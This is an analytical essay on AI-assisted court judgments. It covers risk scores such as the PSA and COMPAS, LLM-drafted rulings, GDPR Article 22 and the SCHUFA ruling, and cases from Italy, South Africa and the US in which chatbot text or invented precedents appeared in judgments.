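# Human control and the right to an explanation in AI-assisted court judgments

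## How courts use algorithms, and the two questions this raises

Courts in many countries use algorithms for part of the work that leads to a judgment. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Others search case law, summarise files or draft rulings. An AI-assisted judgment is a court decision that a person issues after such a program has supplied a score, prediction, summary, legal analysis or text. An automated judgment takes effect without a person having assessed the case. The tools now in courts overwhelmingly assist judges. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) observes that developers have concentrated far more on supporting judges than on replacing them.

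Courts mostly want these tools because they have too much work. *Verantwoord en innovatief* ("responsible and innovative"), the Dutch judiciary's AI strategy, lists a structural shortage of judges, access to justice and long delays as problems that AI might ease (De Rechtspraak, 2025). Few people object to a program that schedules hearings. The dispute is about programs used in reaching the judgment itself, and it raises two questions: whether a human judge must still make the decision, and what explanation the people affected should get.

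### What the tools give a judge

A judge's work on a case falls roughly into five phases: reading the case materials, selecting the facts and issues that matter, assessing them, deciding, and writing the judgment. Paar (2026), who argues that AI cannot fill the role of a judge, instead divides the work into fact-finding, legal assessment and reasoned justification. The five phases make it easier to see how close a tool comes to the decision, because they treat deciding as a separate phase.

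Judges can use AI summaries when they first read a case file. In 2024 the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social-security disputes, experimented with summaries from generative AI, according to de Rechtspraak's *Jaaroverzicht 2024 AI activiteiten Rechtspraak* (2025), an overview of the year's projects. These summaries are often harmless, but a judge who reads five pages instead of three hundred has let the AI make a first selection of the facts. Clerks have always done this for judges, but a judge can ask a clerk why she left a letter out.

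Search tools help with selection more openly. The German system OLGA sorts cases into categories, extracts data such as dates and parties, and finds specific information across thousands of files. Chatbots can also supply facts. In a judgment of 7 June 2024, the Dutch district court of Gelderland disclosed that it had asked ChatGPT about the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity to estimate damages. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025), in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, recounts the case and the criticism that followed, mainly that chatbots can invent facts and give no identifiable source for them.

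A risk score, which belongs to the assessing phase, is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Courts consult these scores at every stage from pretrial release to parole (Lopes, 2025). Most are simple sums, though they are often discussed as AI. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American pretrial tool, uses nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, reports that the PSA's designers appear to have set the weights by running a logistic regression and rounding the resulting odds ratios to whole numbers. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. If an earlier missed court date roughly doubled the odds of another, it would count for two points. To score a new defendant, someone adds up the points.

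COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, is harder to inspect because its maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it, however, found something close to a weighted sum there too. The judge receives a score on a ten-point scale, as Franssen (2023) illustrates in *The use of AI tools in criminal courts* with the American case of Loomis. Sweden uses a tool called OxRec to predict reoffending by inmates. More advanced machine learning is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world example, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

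A predictive model produces a probability, say 35 per cent, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as "high risk", the label the judge sees. A lower threshold puts the label on more people who would have come back to court, while a higher one misses more of those who would not. Which mistake is worse cannot be settled statistically, so the choice of threshold is a normative one, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress. The designers, or the officials who set the threshold, have made that choice before the judge opens the file.

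Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also express the tool's and the judge's predictions in notation. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* covers relevant factors missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner that has little bearing on his future behaviour. The judge has more information than the tool but also more ways to be misled by it, so neither prediction is necessarily more accurate. A prediction is also only one input to the judge's decision. The judge may also weigh deterrence or retribution, and an estimate of future behaviour has no bearing on either.

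Outcome prediction goes further than a risk score because it estimates the ruling itself. COHUBICOL, a research project on computation and law, traces the use of machine learning for this purpose to work by Mackaay and Robillard in 1974. It adds that very few commercial products offer outcome prediction, even after a surge of research since 2015. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, analyses case law and can predict how a case will end.

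*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a test set of Swiss court decisions, shows how such prediction works. It gives models only the section of each decision that sets out the facts, and the models must predict one of two labels, approval or dismissal. The paper also reports court clerks' estimates of how long each part of a decision takes to draft. The clerks put the facts at about 10 per cent of the time, the legal considerations at 85 per cent and the outcome at 5 per cent (in criminal law 45, 50 and 5). The models therefore go straight from the facts to the outcome and skip the legal considerations, on which judges and clerks spend most of their effort. They also start from facts that a court has already selected and organised, which makes their task easier than that of a judge with a fresh file.

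Courts can also check judges by comparing their rulings with past cases. Chinese courts use a system that issues "abnormal judgment warnings" when a ruling departs from earlier ones. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja regards these warnings as pressure on judges to conform, although the judge still formally decides.

Algorithms can also draft text in the last phase, writing up, which large language models have changed most. These models learn from vast amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece. The Rotterdam District Court tested one on criminal verdicts. According to NL Times' *Rotterdam Court tests artificial intelligence as writing aid in criminal verdicts*, the model drafted only the passage that explains the sentence, and the judiciary said that the model took no part in the decision. A model can also write the whole ruling, and the Brazilian system INACIA comes close to this. It reads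 a case, classifies it as "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive", and gives reasons.

Fluent drafts can hide poor reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber. With legal texts retrieved for it, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4 per cent of questions correctly. The judges who assessed the models' written judgments found the format and tone convincing at first glance but the reasoning poor. One of their comments was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may well reason better, but better prose also makes the remaining errors harder to see.

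No court in these examples lets a machine decide the case. But judges see a risk label just before they decide, and a complete draft judgment already includes an outcome. Whether the judge has then made the decision herself depends on how she uses the label or draft.

### How common the tools are

*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) reports that over 40 per cent of the judges interviewed for UNESCO's 2023 survey, in more than 90 countries, had used algorithmic systems in their work. Writers on this subject cite this figure most often, but it is out of date because it predates most of the assistants that courts have built for themselves. It also doesn't distinguish between using a search engine and using a system to draft a verdict.

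Later evidence gives more detail but fewer numbers. In April 2026 the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* summarised interviews with a small group of judges in different jurisdictions. These judges use generative AI to condense long transcripts, organise research and explain technical terms before an expert testifies. Some upload procedural rules and local regulations and instruct the system to answer only from those documents and cite its sources. Others have it rewrite rulings in plain language for people without a lawyer. The interviews don't show how the average judge works, because the researchers deliberately chose early adopters. The paper also raises the risk of "shadow use", where judges hide their use of AI because they fear sanctions, which is another reason to distrust low counts.

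The use of AI in Dutch courts is unusually well documented. Interest is strong, but the rules are tight. In 2024, 400 people attended a conference on AI, half of them judges or legal staff, and courts afterwards sent in more than thirty requests to use it. In December 2025 the judiciary released RechtspraakGPT, its own assistant for structuring, summarising and rewriting text. According to Hogeschool Leiden's slides *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak* (March 2026), the assistant is meant for tasks outside the "primary process" of handling cases. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and has no connection to the web. The Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and clerks to use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

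In a reply to a freedom-of-information request that same month, de Rechtspraak (2025) stated that it did not use AI in its primary processes and that judges assessed cases without it. This seems hard to reconcile with the Rotterdam trial, in which a model wrote part of the reasons for real sentences, or at least for a real type of ruling. The trial may have ended by then, or the judiciary may count drafting as support. If it does, its answer to whether judges use AI depends on whether writing the reasons is part of judging.

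Overall, risk scores are the established use of algorithms in court, especially in the United States, where nearly all the research on them comes from. Using algorithms to draft rulings is newer, and courts are still trying it out.

### Two invented cases

A 22-year-old man charged with burglary appears before a bail judge, who has about ten minutes to decide whether to release or detain him. Her screen shows the words "high risk". The rating comes from a points table much like the PSA's, which gives the man six points for his risk of missing court, the minimum for "high risk". About 35 in 100 past defendants with that total missed a court date. Two of his points come from a hearing he missed a year ago, and without them he would have been rated "moderate". The judge sees neither the points nor the threshold. The man's lawyer says that he was in hospital on the day of that hearing and has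 since moved in with his sister, but the table has no entry for either fact.

In another building, a small-claims judge has twenty files to finish in a day. In one of them, a tenant wants her deposit of 1,800 euros back, and the landlord has kept all of it because of a burn in the kitchen worktop. From the sixty-page file, a language model has drafted a complete four-page ruling, with facts, law, reasons and an order that the landlord keep 1,200 euros and repay 600. Neither party knows that the draft exists. It reads well, but it relies on the landlord's invoice for a new worktop and leaves out a photograph on page 41 that the tenant took on the day she moved in, which already shows the burn.

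If the small-claims judge reads the file, finds the photograph and rewrites the order, the ruling is clearly AI-assisted. If she signs after a glance at the last page, she has issued the judgment without anyone assessing the case. The ruling then fits the descriptions of both an assisted and an automated judgment, and her signature alone does not show which it was. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja's distinction between "supportive" and "substitutive" AI has the same problem, because it depends on who holds final authority, and a judge who signs unread drafts still has full authority.

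### Who must decide, and what must be explained

The two cases raise two questions. The first is whether the judge's own assessment of the facts and the law must settle the outcome, or whether it is enough that she could have departed from the label or the draft. The second is what the court must explain. The man may want to know why he is in a cell, or why the tool gave him six points. The tenant may want the court's reasons for the 1,200 euros, or to be told that a model wrote them.

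These two questions are separate, though people often treat them as one because they assume that a human judge gives an explanation and a machine does not. Two variations on the bail case show the difference. In the first, the judge ignores the label, listens to the lawyer, finds the story about the hospital unconvincing and orders detention in one line, without reasons. The man has had a human decision but has learned nothing about why he was detained. In the second, a statute requires detention for everyone with six points or more, and no judge looks at the file. The court gives the man the full table, his own points, the threshold, and the information that the missed hearing made the difference. He can check the sum and point out an error in it. This is a better account of the outcome than many defendants get from a judge, even though nobody has judged his case.

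The tenant's case is less clear-cut because her ruling gives many reasons. Judges have a duty to give reasons, and these four pages might formally meet it. But the reasons given justify the order and may not accurately describe how the model arrived at it. In an interview published in June (University of Amsterdam, 2026), a researcher points out that large language models do a great deal of work very cheaply but "are not faithfully explainable", which means nobody can yet reliably explain how a system produced a particular output. Explainable models could replace them, but this would take time and money. A court that uses large language models to draft rulings cheaply may therefore issue more written reasons than before while knowing less about how they were produced.

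The two questions affect each other in practice. A judge who cannot see that two of the six points come from one missed hearing is unlikely to notice that the lawyer's story about the hospital bears on the score. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that litigants who do not know why a system generated a certain text or argument cannot say whether it rested on correct grounds. The tenant is even worse off, because she does not know that a system was involved. She could appeal and send in the photograph again, but she would be arguing on the assumption that the judge had looked at it and was not persuaded.

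## When the judge, and not the tool, has decided

A judge is decisive if her own assessment of the facts and the law settles the outcome, whatever the tool suggested. People who write about court tools often ask instead for a "human in the loop", which can mean that a judge signs the output, has the power to override it, checks it for mistakes, or assesses the case herself. Only the last makes her decisive, but courts and legislators often accept one of the others.

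### Four grades of involvement

A judge who signs an order is answerable for it. If the small-claims judge glances at the last page of the draft and signs, the landlord keeps 1,200 euros, and the order has the same legal force as if she had studied the file. But she would have signed just as readily if the model had written 900 euros, so she added nothing to the order's content.

An override is a judge's departure from the tool's recommendation. Judges need the power to override because, if a statute required detention for everyone with six points, a judge who read the whole file could not act on what she found there. But the power comes with the office, so having it doesn't show that the judge, and not the tool, decided a particular case. The bail judge still has it when she detains everyone marked "high risk" without asking any questions. She also has little idea when to use it, because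 her screen doesn't show how close a defendant came to being marked "moderate".

In *Judges under AI scrutiny*, the South African attorney Nzimande goes further than this and asks for a decision-maker who actively reviews the output and can override it before it takes effect. This is checking, because the judge starts from the output and looks for mistakes in it. Suppose the small-claims judge spends twenty minutes on the draft. The invoice is in the file, the sum is right, and the draft states the law correctly. Every statement passes, but the tenant still loses 1,200 euros because the draft omits the photograph on page 41 and the judge never considers it.

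In ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck sees value in judges using AI on evidence if they check its work against the original records, including what it left out and what it assumed. This is a good standard, but a judge who meets it is assessing the case herself, because to know what a draft has left out of a sixty-page file, she has to read all sixty pages and work out which of them matter.

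Checking helps the man at the bail hearing even less. If his judge has the full points table, she can add up his six points again. She will find no error, because the missed hearing is on his record and the tool has worked as its designers intended, but the check doesn't cover the hospital or the sister.

A fluent draft can also tempt a judge to stop deliberating too soon. Quattrociocchi (2026), writing in the Italian legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, warns that the quality of the output can come before the act of judging and sometimes replace it. On this view, the risk comes from ordinary use of the tools, and a lower error rate wouldn't remove it.

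A judge who reaches her own assessment forms a view of what happened and what the law requires, and could defend the order without consulting the tool's text. In ten minutes, the bail judge can ask whether the hospital has confirmed the stay, find out how settled the man is at his sister's, and consider the answers alongside the figure behind the label, which is that about 65 in 100 people with his total came to court. She may still agree with the tool and detain him, and the decision would be her own.

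The words "whatever the tool suggested" need care, because a risk score is information that may properly change a judge's mind. She might have released the man if the label had read "moderate", but that alone doesn't make the tool the decider, any more than a psychiatrist decides a case when the judge relies on the psychiatrist's report. Who decided depends on whether the judge knew what the score meant and weighed it against what it left out.

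The test for drafts should be stricter, because a draft adds no facts to the file. If the small-claims judge would also have signed a draft that was written from the same sixty pages but ordered the landlord to repay everything, then the draft determined the outcome. Researchers can run this test by giving judges different drafts for the same file, but nobody can run it on a case that is already over.

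A judge can decide a case without writing the ruling herself. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* describes a 1999 South African arbitration in which the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, had his assistant write the first draft of the award. The assistant, who tells the story, worked from Reynolds' views and under his direction, and Reynolds then made substantive edits. The losing company claimed that he had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the parties had agreed, at least by implication, that he could use such help. The tenant has not agreed to such help. Reynolds had also formed a view before his assistant started drafting, whereas the model in the tenant's case received the file without any view from the judge. If the small-claims judge had read the file first and told the model what to order and why, the model would have done roughly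 what Reynolds' assistant did.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

European data-protection law contains the most developed legal test of whether a human or a machine has decided. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The meaning of "solely" matters because, if any human act took a decision outside the article, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone approve the machine's output without reviewing it.

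The 2017 guidelines on automated decision-making from the EU's data-protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The person therefore also needs enough time, because someone who has one day to review twenty files cannot consider all the data in any of them.

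These criteria separate the two invented cases quite well. The bail judge has authority and competence but little information and very little time. The small-claims judge has authority, competence and the complete file, but she lacks time, or perhaps the will to open it. Authority corresponds to the power to override. Competence, information and time make a real assessment possible, but a judge can have all three and still sign without reading. Only the requirement to consider the data describes something the judge has to do, and it is also the hardest for an outsider to verify.

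The GDPR would cover the tenant's case in an EU country. Criminal courts come under a separate 2016 directive, so the man accused of burglary would have to rely on the similar ban in its Article 11. Enforcement is awkward in both cases because data-protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Complaints are left to the judiciary's own bodies or to a higher court.

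In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what happens when a machine produces a score and someone else acts on it. Lawyers usually call the ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), "SCHUFA" after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

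If SCHUFA was right about that last point, Article 22 did not apply to it. The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The second condition was met because a machine had calculated the score. For the third, the Court relied on a finding by the German court that banks refuse a loan in "almost all cases" where the score is too low. Because the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, the Court held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

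So the Court asked how much depended on the score, which was produced without human involvement, rather than how carefully bank staff consider loan applications. It did this to close a gap in the right to an explanation. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would have no duty to explain it, and the bank, which might have such a duty, generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

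Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. According to the Court, these safeguards include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The contract and consent exceptions don't fit a court judgment, so a court tool that fell under Article 22 would need a law to authorise it.

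The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would reword Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes how the package split in two. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the part about AI on 7 May 2026, while the other part progressed more slowly. On 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text on the GDPR and related laws, was still a draft for delegations to discuss. Article 22 had therefore not changed by then, and the wording that SCHUFA interprets was still in force.

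### The judge who nearly always follows the score

Suppose the bail judge detains 95 of every 100 people whom the tool marks "high risk", which is close to "almost all cases". If courts read the criminal-law directive as the CJEU read the GDPR, the man could argue that the points table had already decided his case, even though a judge was in the courtroom.

The argument is serious, but the man doesn't have the evidence it needs. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, points out that the CJEU took its description of the banks' behaviour from the German court, so the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact. The man knows only his own case. He would need figures on hundreds of others, which only the court or the authorities could supply.

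The figures might also mislead him. Suppose two judges each follow the label 95 times in 100. The first hears every lawyer and usually agrees with the label, perhaps because the table counts the same missed hearings and old convictions that she would count anyway. The second hears nobody and departs from the label only on a whim. Both follow the label in "almost all cases", but only the second draws strongly on the score. That difference is all that matters in comparing the two judges, but it hardly mattered for the banks, because the case didn't depend on any loan officer's independent assessment.

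Comparing people just below and just above a risk threshold can help show whether the judge or the tool is deciding. Someone with five points is only slightly less likely to miss court than someone with six, but the label changes from "moderate" to "high". A judge who makes her own assessment should therefore detain people with six points only slightly more often. If she detains 20 per cent of those with five points and 95 per cent of those with six, the label accounts for most of the difference. This comparison is much more informative than the rate at which she agrees with the tool, but it describes a pattern across cases and would not prove how she decided any one of them.

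The finding about the banks also concerned only low scores, which nearly always led to a refusal. It doesn't show that good scores nearly always led to a loan. A judge might likewise follow every "high risk" label but think hard about everyone else. Her overall rate of agreement with the tool could look acceptable, even though the tool would still decide the cases of the people with the most to lose.

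It seems that SCHUFA can cover risk scores in court without also covering breathalysers, at least where the law treats the scores as advice. Judges presumably convict in almost all cases where a driver's reading is over the limit, but few people would say that the breathalyser has decided those cases. The legislature has defined the offence by the reading and made it decisive. By contrast, no law requires detention at six points on a risk table. The judge has to decide whether the prediction justifies detention, and if she never does, the people who set the threshold have decided for her.

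The SCHUFA judgment applies more closely to some court tools than to others. Equivant, the secretive maker of COMPAS, is in much the same position towards a court as SCHUFA is towards a bank. A court that adds up the points itself has the scoring table and can disclose it, so the gap in protection that worried the CJEU would be smaller.

### Chatbot phrases in a signed ruling

Risk scores leave a record, but a language model used to help draft a ruling leaves no trace in the text unless somebody makes a mistake, as several judges have. A civil ruling from Oristano, in Sardinia, contained text that plainly came from a chatbot: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment". The losing company appealed, but the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in an order of July 2026, which the press reported in October.

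According to Dire's news-agency report *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza*, the court accepted that someone had evidently used generative AI in drafting the ruling. It held, however, that this did not prove that the judge had delegated to the algorithm the interpretation, evaluation or decision that the law reserves to him. The company had to prove such delegation. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* in effect calls the result an acquittal for lack of evidence.

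Accounts differ on who wrote the ruling. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* attributes it to the Tribunal of Oristano. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing an Italian newspaper, attributes it to a justice of the peace, who handles minor civil cases. RMF24 also reports that the company's lawyers have gone to Italy's Supreme Court and intend to argue that copying part of a chatbot conversation into a judgment was a gross error.

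The Cagliari court was right as a matter of logic. The rest of the stray sentence introduced a paragraph as consistent with the approach the user wanted to take, which suggests that the judge already had an approach. But chatbots routinely write such things, and the judge's instruction may have been no more than "reject the claim". The sentence is compatible with the judge having worked out everything or nothing beforehand. When the evidence is this thin, the party with the burden of proof loses, and in Cagliari that was the company.

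One of the lawyers' two objections came from the Associazione nazionale forense, a lawyers' association, which called the order plainly contradictory because Italian courts have penalised lawyers for using AI in similar circumstances. The comparison is only partly fair, because the lawyers in La Verità's examples cited invented rulings, and none of the reports mentions an invented ruling in the Oristano judgment.

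Matteo Pinna, who heads the Cagliari bar, raised a more fundamental objection. He told L'Unione Sarda that a judge shows she has understood the case through the reasons she gives, and that a judge who delegates them will not notice when the reasoning fails. Writing out the reasons for a conclusion can reveal that it is weak, and a judge who leaves the writing to a model loses that check. She hasn't necessarily let the model decide, but drafting and deciding are less separate than the Cagliari court assumed in its order.

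A tax ruling from Palermo shows how much an outsider can read into such a slip. On 17 February, the tax court filed judgment 981/2026, which rejected a taxpayer's challenge to a notice that the authorities would immobilise a vehicle. The court had left a chatbot's message between the facts and the reasons, in which the chatbot reported that it had removed duplications and that the text was ready to go into the judgment. In *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive*, published in Domani, a lawyer first concludes that nobody had reread the text. He then asks how much attention the judges gave the rest if they overlooked something so conspicuous.

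He then argues that the judges may have decided the case themselves. The chatbot's output also included a note that the closing part had been adjusted to match the order on costs, so somebody must have settled the outcome before asking for help. The chatbot may only have tidied a finished draft. If so, the judges reached their own assessment and then failed to check the text that went out under their names. They would have been both decisive and careless, which is possible because the four grades do not build on one another. A leftover phrase is good evidence that nobody checked the final text, but poor evidence about who decided the case.

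In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, reportedly treated such traces more strictly, annulling a criminal conviction because the judgment contained chatbot text. If the reports are accurate, the court did not make the defendant prove what had gone on in the judge's mind. There is a case for being stricter when someone's liberty is at stake. Franco Villa, who speaks for the criminal lawyers' chamber, told L'Unione Sarda that a slip like the one in Oristano would have been more serious in a criminal trial.

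In a January 2023 ruling on the medical costs of an autistic child, a Colombian judge included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024 and reportedly found no breach of due process, because he had reached his decision before he turned to the chatbot. The order of events was the same as in the Reynolds arbitration, with a chatbot in place of the assistant. The court could discuss this order because the judge had disclosed the exchange, but it largely had to take his word for what came first.

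### Invented precedents

Invented citations are different evidence from a leftover phrase, which may appear in a judgment whose reasons are sound. They are defects in the reasoning itself, because a precedent that does not exist cannot support a conclusion, whoever put it there.

The fullest judicial discussion of the problem is in the Johannesburg High Court's *FJL v TGO* (2026), which three judges heard on 12 May and decided on 31 July. Two separated parents disagreed about whether their children should stay at a private school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, had ruled that they should stay while the father pursued a further appeal. The father's lawyers then found eleven discrepancies in the ruling's citations. A senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed them, according to the Law Society of South Africa's *Professional Affairs Newsletter*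 (2026).

Some citations gave the right case name but the wrong reference. Others gave a correct reference but attached a passage that was not in the judgment. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, did not exist. Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026) reports that it was cited to support the finding that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable. A court could easily reach that conclusion without a precedent, which is perhaps why nobody felt the need to look the case up.

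The father argued that, whatever had caused the errors, the acting judge could not have properly considered the cases he cited, so the application should be heard again. The three judges dismissed the appeal because they found that the order was correct. In a separate ruling, Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the case that did not exist, but made no finding that anyone had used it.

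Section 34 of South Africa's Constitution gives people the right to have a legal dispute decided by a court in a fair public hearing. According to allAfrica, the judge said she would not have hesitated to find an infringement of this right if she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and "the true decision-maker was a machine". Like the court in Cagliari, she was concerned with who had really decided. Unlike that court, she responded to the uncertainty by sending her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, for investigation, but this did not give the parents a new hearing.

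According to ITWeb's report on the missing rulebook, Opperman also made a distinction that cuts across the four grades. It separates using AI for help from relying on it to decide a case or to be the "verifier of last instance". A judge may let a model find a precedent, but a human has to be the last to confirm that it exists. ITWeb also reports that another South African judge, Bezuidenhout, found in a January 2025 case that only two of the nine citations in an application were of real cases. When she asked ChatGPT about one she could not find, it answered that the case existed and was relevant. Models have improved since then, but a judge who has the same kind of tool write a citation and confirm it has still not verified it.

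The order survived in Johannesburg because three other judges had examined the dispute and reached the same result, which made up for whatever was missing in the lower court. Legal systems probably repair such failures most often in this way, but it works only for people who can appeal to a court that examines the merits. For a tenant in a dispute over a worktop, an appeal may cost more than the 1,200 euros at stake.

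South Africa's Labour Court avoided the question of who had decided in a case about a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* reports that two of the four authorities the chairperson cited were fictitious and that he had materially misrepresented a third. The municipality suggested that he must have had other cases in mind. Judge Allen-Yaman rejected this because readers of a ruling should not have to guess which case its author meant. Although a disciplinary hearing is not a court, the same reasoning applies readily to judges.

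She then considered both possible explanations. If the chairperson had relied blindly on an AI tool, his ruling could not stand. If he had made the errors himself, he had not taken the chance to explain them when the employees asked him to step down. The unexplained errors were then prima facie evidence, sufficient unless rebutted, that he had not applied an independent mind to the law. Either way, the employees had shown enough for the court to halt the hearing until it could review his rulings. This was an interim remedy, which requires less proof than a final one. Still, the employees did not have to prove which program the chairperson had used or what he had typed into it.

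The Supreme Court of India has gone further on the remedy. ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* reports that Allen-Yaman relied on the Indian court's July 2026 judgment. It held that courts should set aside a ruling that rests on "fake and hallucinated" sources, because such sources damage the integrity of what judges decide. That year the court also treated a judge's reliance on fabricated rulings as possible misconduct. To have a judgment set aside under this approach, a party has to show only that the precedents are false, which anyone with access to a law library can do.

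This seems too strict if it applies to every false citation. Judges miscited cases long before chatbots, and one wrong reference in a well-reasoned forty-page ruling is no reason to start again. The Johannesburg appeal shows the opposite risk, since three judges thought the order correct even though the ruling contained eleven false or inaccurate citations. A sensible middle course would be for courts to ask whether the reasoning still holds without the false authorities. If it does, correcting the text may be enough, but otherwise the ruling should be set aside, and nobody has to determine whether the machine or the judge is to blame.

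Two American federal judges withdrew their own orders in 2025 after the parties pointed out errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's ruling in a shareholders' lawsuit contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case. Both judges issued or promised a replacement, and no court had to decide whether AI was responsible.

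The explanation came out only because a senator, Chuck Grassley, asked for one. In letters of October 2025, Neals attributed the errors to a law student intern who had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate attributed them to a law clerk who had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help write the draft. Both said that the text had gone out before the usual review, yet each order had the full force of a federal judge's authority. The parties could see that something was wrong, but they could not have learned the reason from the orders.

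### What a party can prove

In all these cases the party could read the text but had no access to the deliberation behind it. Courts have good reasons to keep a judge's thinking private. In Johannesburg, Opperman would not discuss the errors with the acting judge even informally, because the litigants could not have followed the conversation. This was fair to him and to the litigants, but as a result the acting judge, who knew the answer, gave no evidence in the appeal.

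Suspicion that a tool decided a case arises from editing slips, false citations and judges' own admissions, but the first two are poor evidence of whether the judge or the tool decided. A judge who studies a file for a week and then has a chatbot polish her prose can end up in the newspapers because of one leftover chatbot sentence, while a judge who signs drafts unread escapes notice if they contain no visible errors. As models invent fewer cases and courts build tools that insert text without chat messages, fewer of these errors will come to light, but the number of drafts signed unread may not fall.

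The burden of proof therefore matters more than the definition of delegation. In Cagliari the party had to show that the judge had handed over the decision, which is close to impossible without an admission from the judge. Under data-protection law, by contrast, whoever controls the processing of personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's principles, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. A court could often do that, because it has the chat history and may have a record of when the judge opened the file.

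Judges reasonably fear this second approach. If every losing party could demand an account of how the judge decided, many would, and some would do it to put pressure on her. The Labour Court avoids most of this problem by requiring the party first to point to a concrete defect in the ruling. Only then does the decision-maker have to explain it, and silence counts against him. This puts the burden on the person who has the evidence without opening every judgment to an inquiry.

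The tenant would gain little even from that. Her ruling contains no stray chatbot phrases or invented precedents, so nothing in it suggests that AI was used. But the reasons never mention her photograph. On appeal, she can argue that the court ignored evidence that could have changed the outcome, and she does not need to know whether a judge or a model overlooked it.

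## Laws and guidelines that reserve judgments to people

Even if the small-claims judge admitted that she had signed the draft unread, the tenant would still need a rule that forbids it. Governments, courts and international bodies have often declared that people must decide cases, but most of these declarations are not binding. Much of the binding law does not ban automated judgments and only requires the makers and users of a tool to supervise it. A court can meet this requirement by equipping and training the people who use the tool, even if one of its judges signs whatever the tool drafts.

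### Statutes that forbid automated decisions

The man at the bail hearing would rely first on Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, the counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him, as detention does. But EU or national law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive alone would therefore allow a parliament to introduce automatic detention at six points, as long as defendants could ask for a person to intervene, though the right to a fair trial might prevent this. The directive also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, whether or not a human took part.

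Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further. Its Article 15, in force since October of that year, reserves to the magistrate every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the ruling itself. The article has no exception for small claims and doesn't contain the word "solely". It comes close to requiring a decisive judge by statute. An Italian judge who signed the tenant's draft unread would have broken this law by leaving the assessment of the evidence to a model.

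Article 15 does not, however, void a ruling that breaches it or set a penalty for the judge, so the losing party has to use the ordinary routes of appeal. The company in the Oristano case tried this and failed because it could not prove that the judge had delegated anything.

Article 47 of France's data-protection act, a rule that dates back to 1978, prohibits courts from basing a decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of his personality. This applies even if the processing is not the sole basis for the court's decision, whereas for most other decisions the act restricts automated processing only when it is the sole basis. A French judge who considered the file and made the decision herself could therefore still be in breach if she detained someone because of a score produced by such processing.

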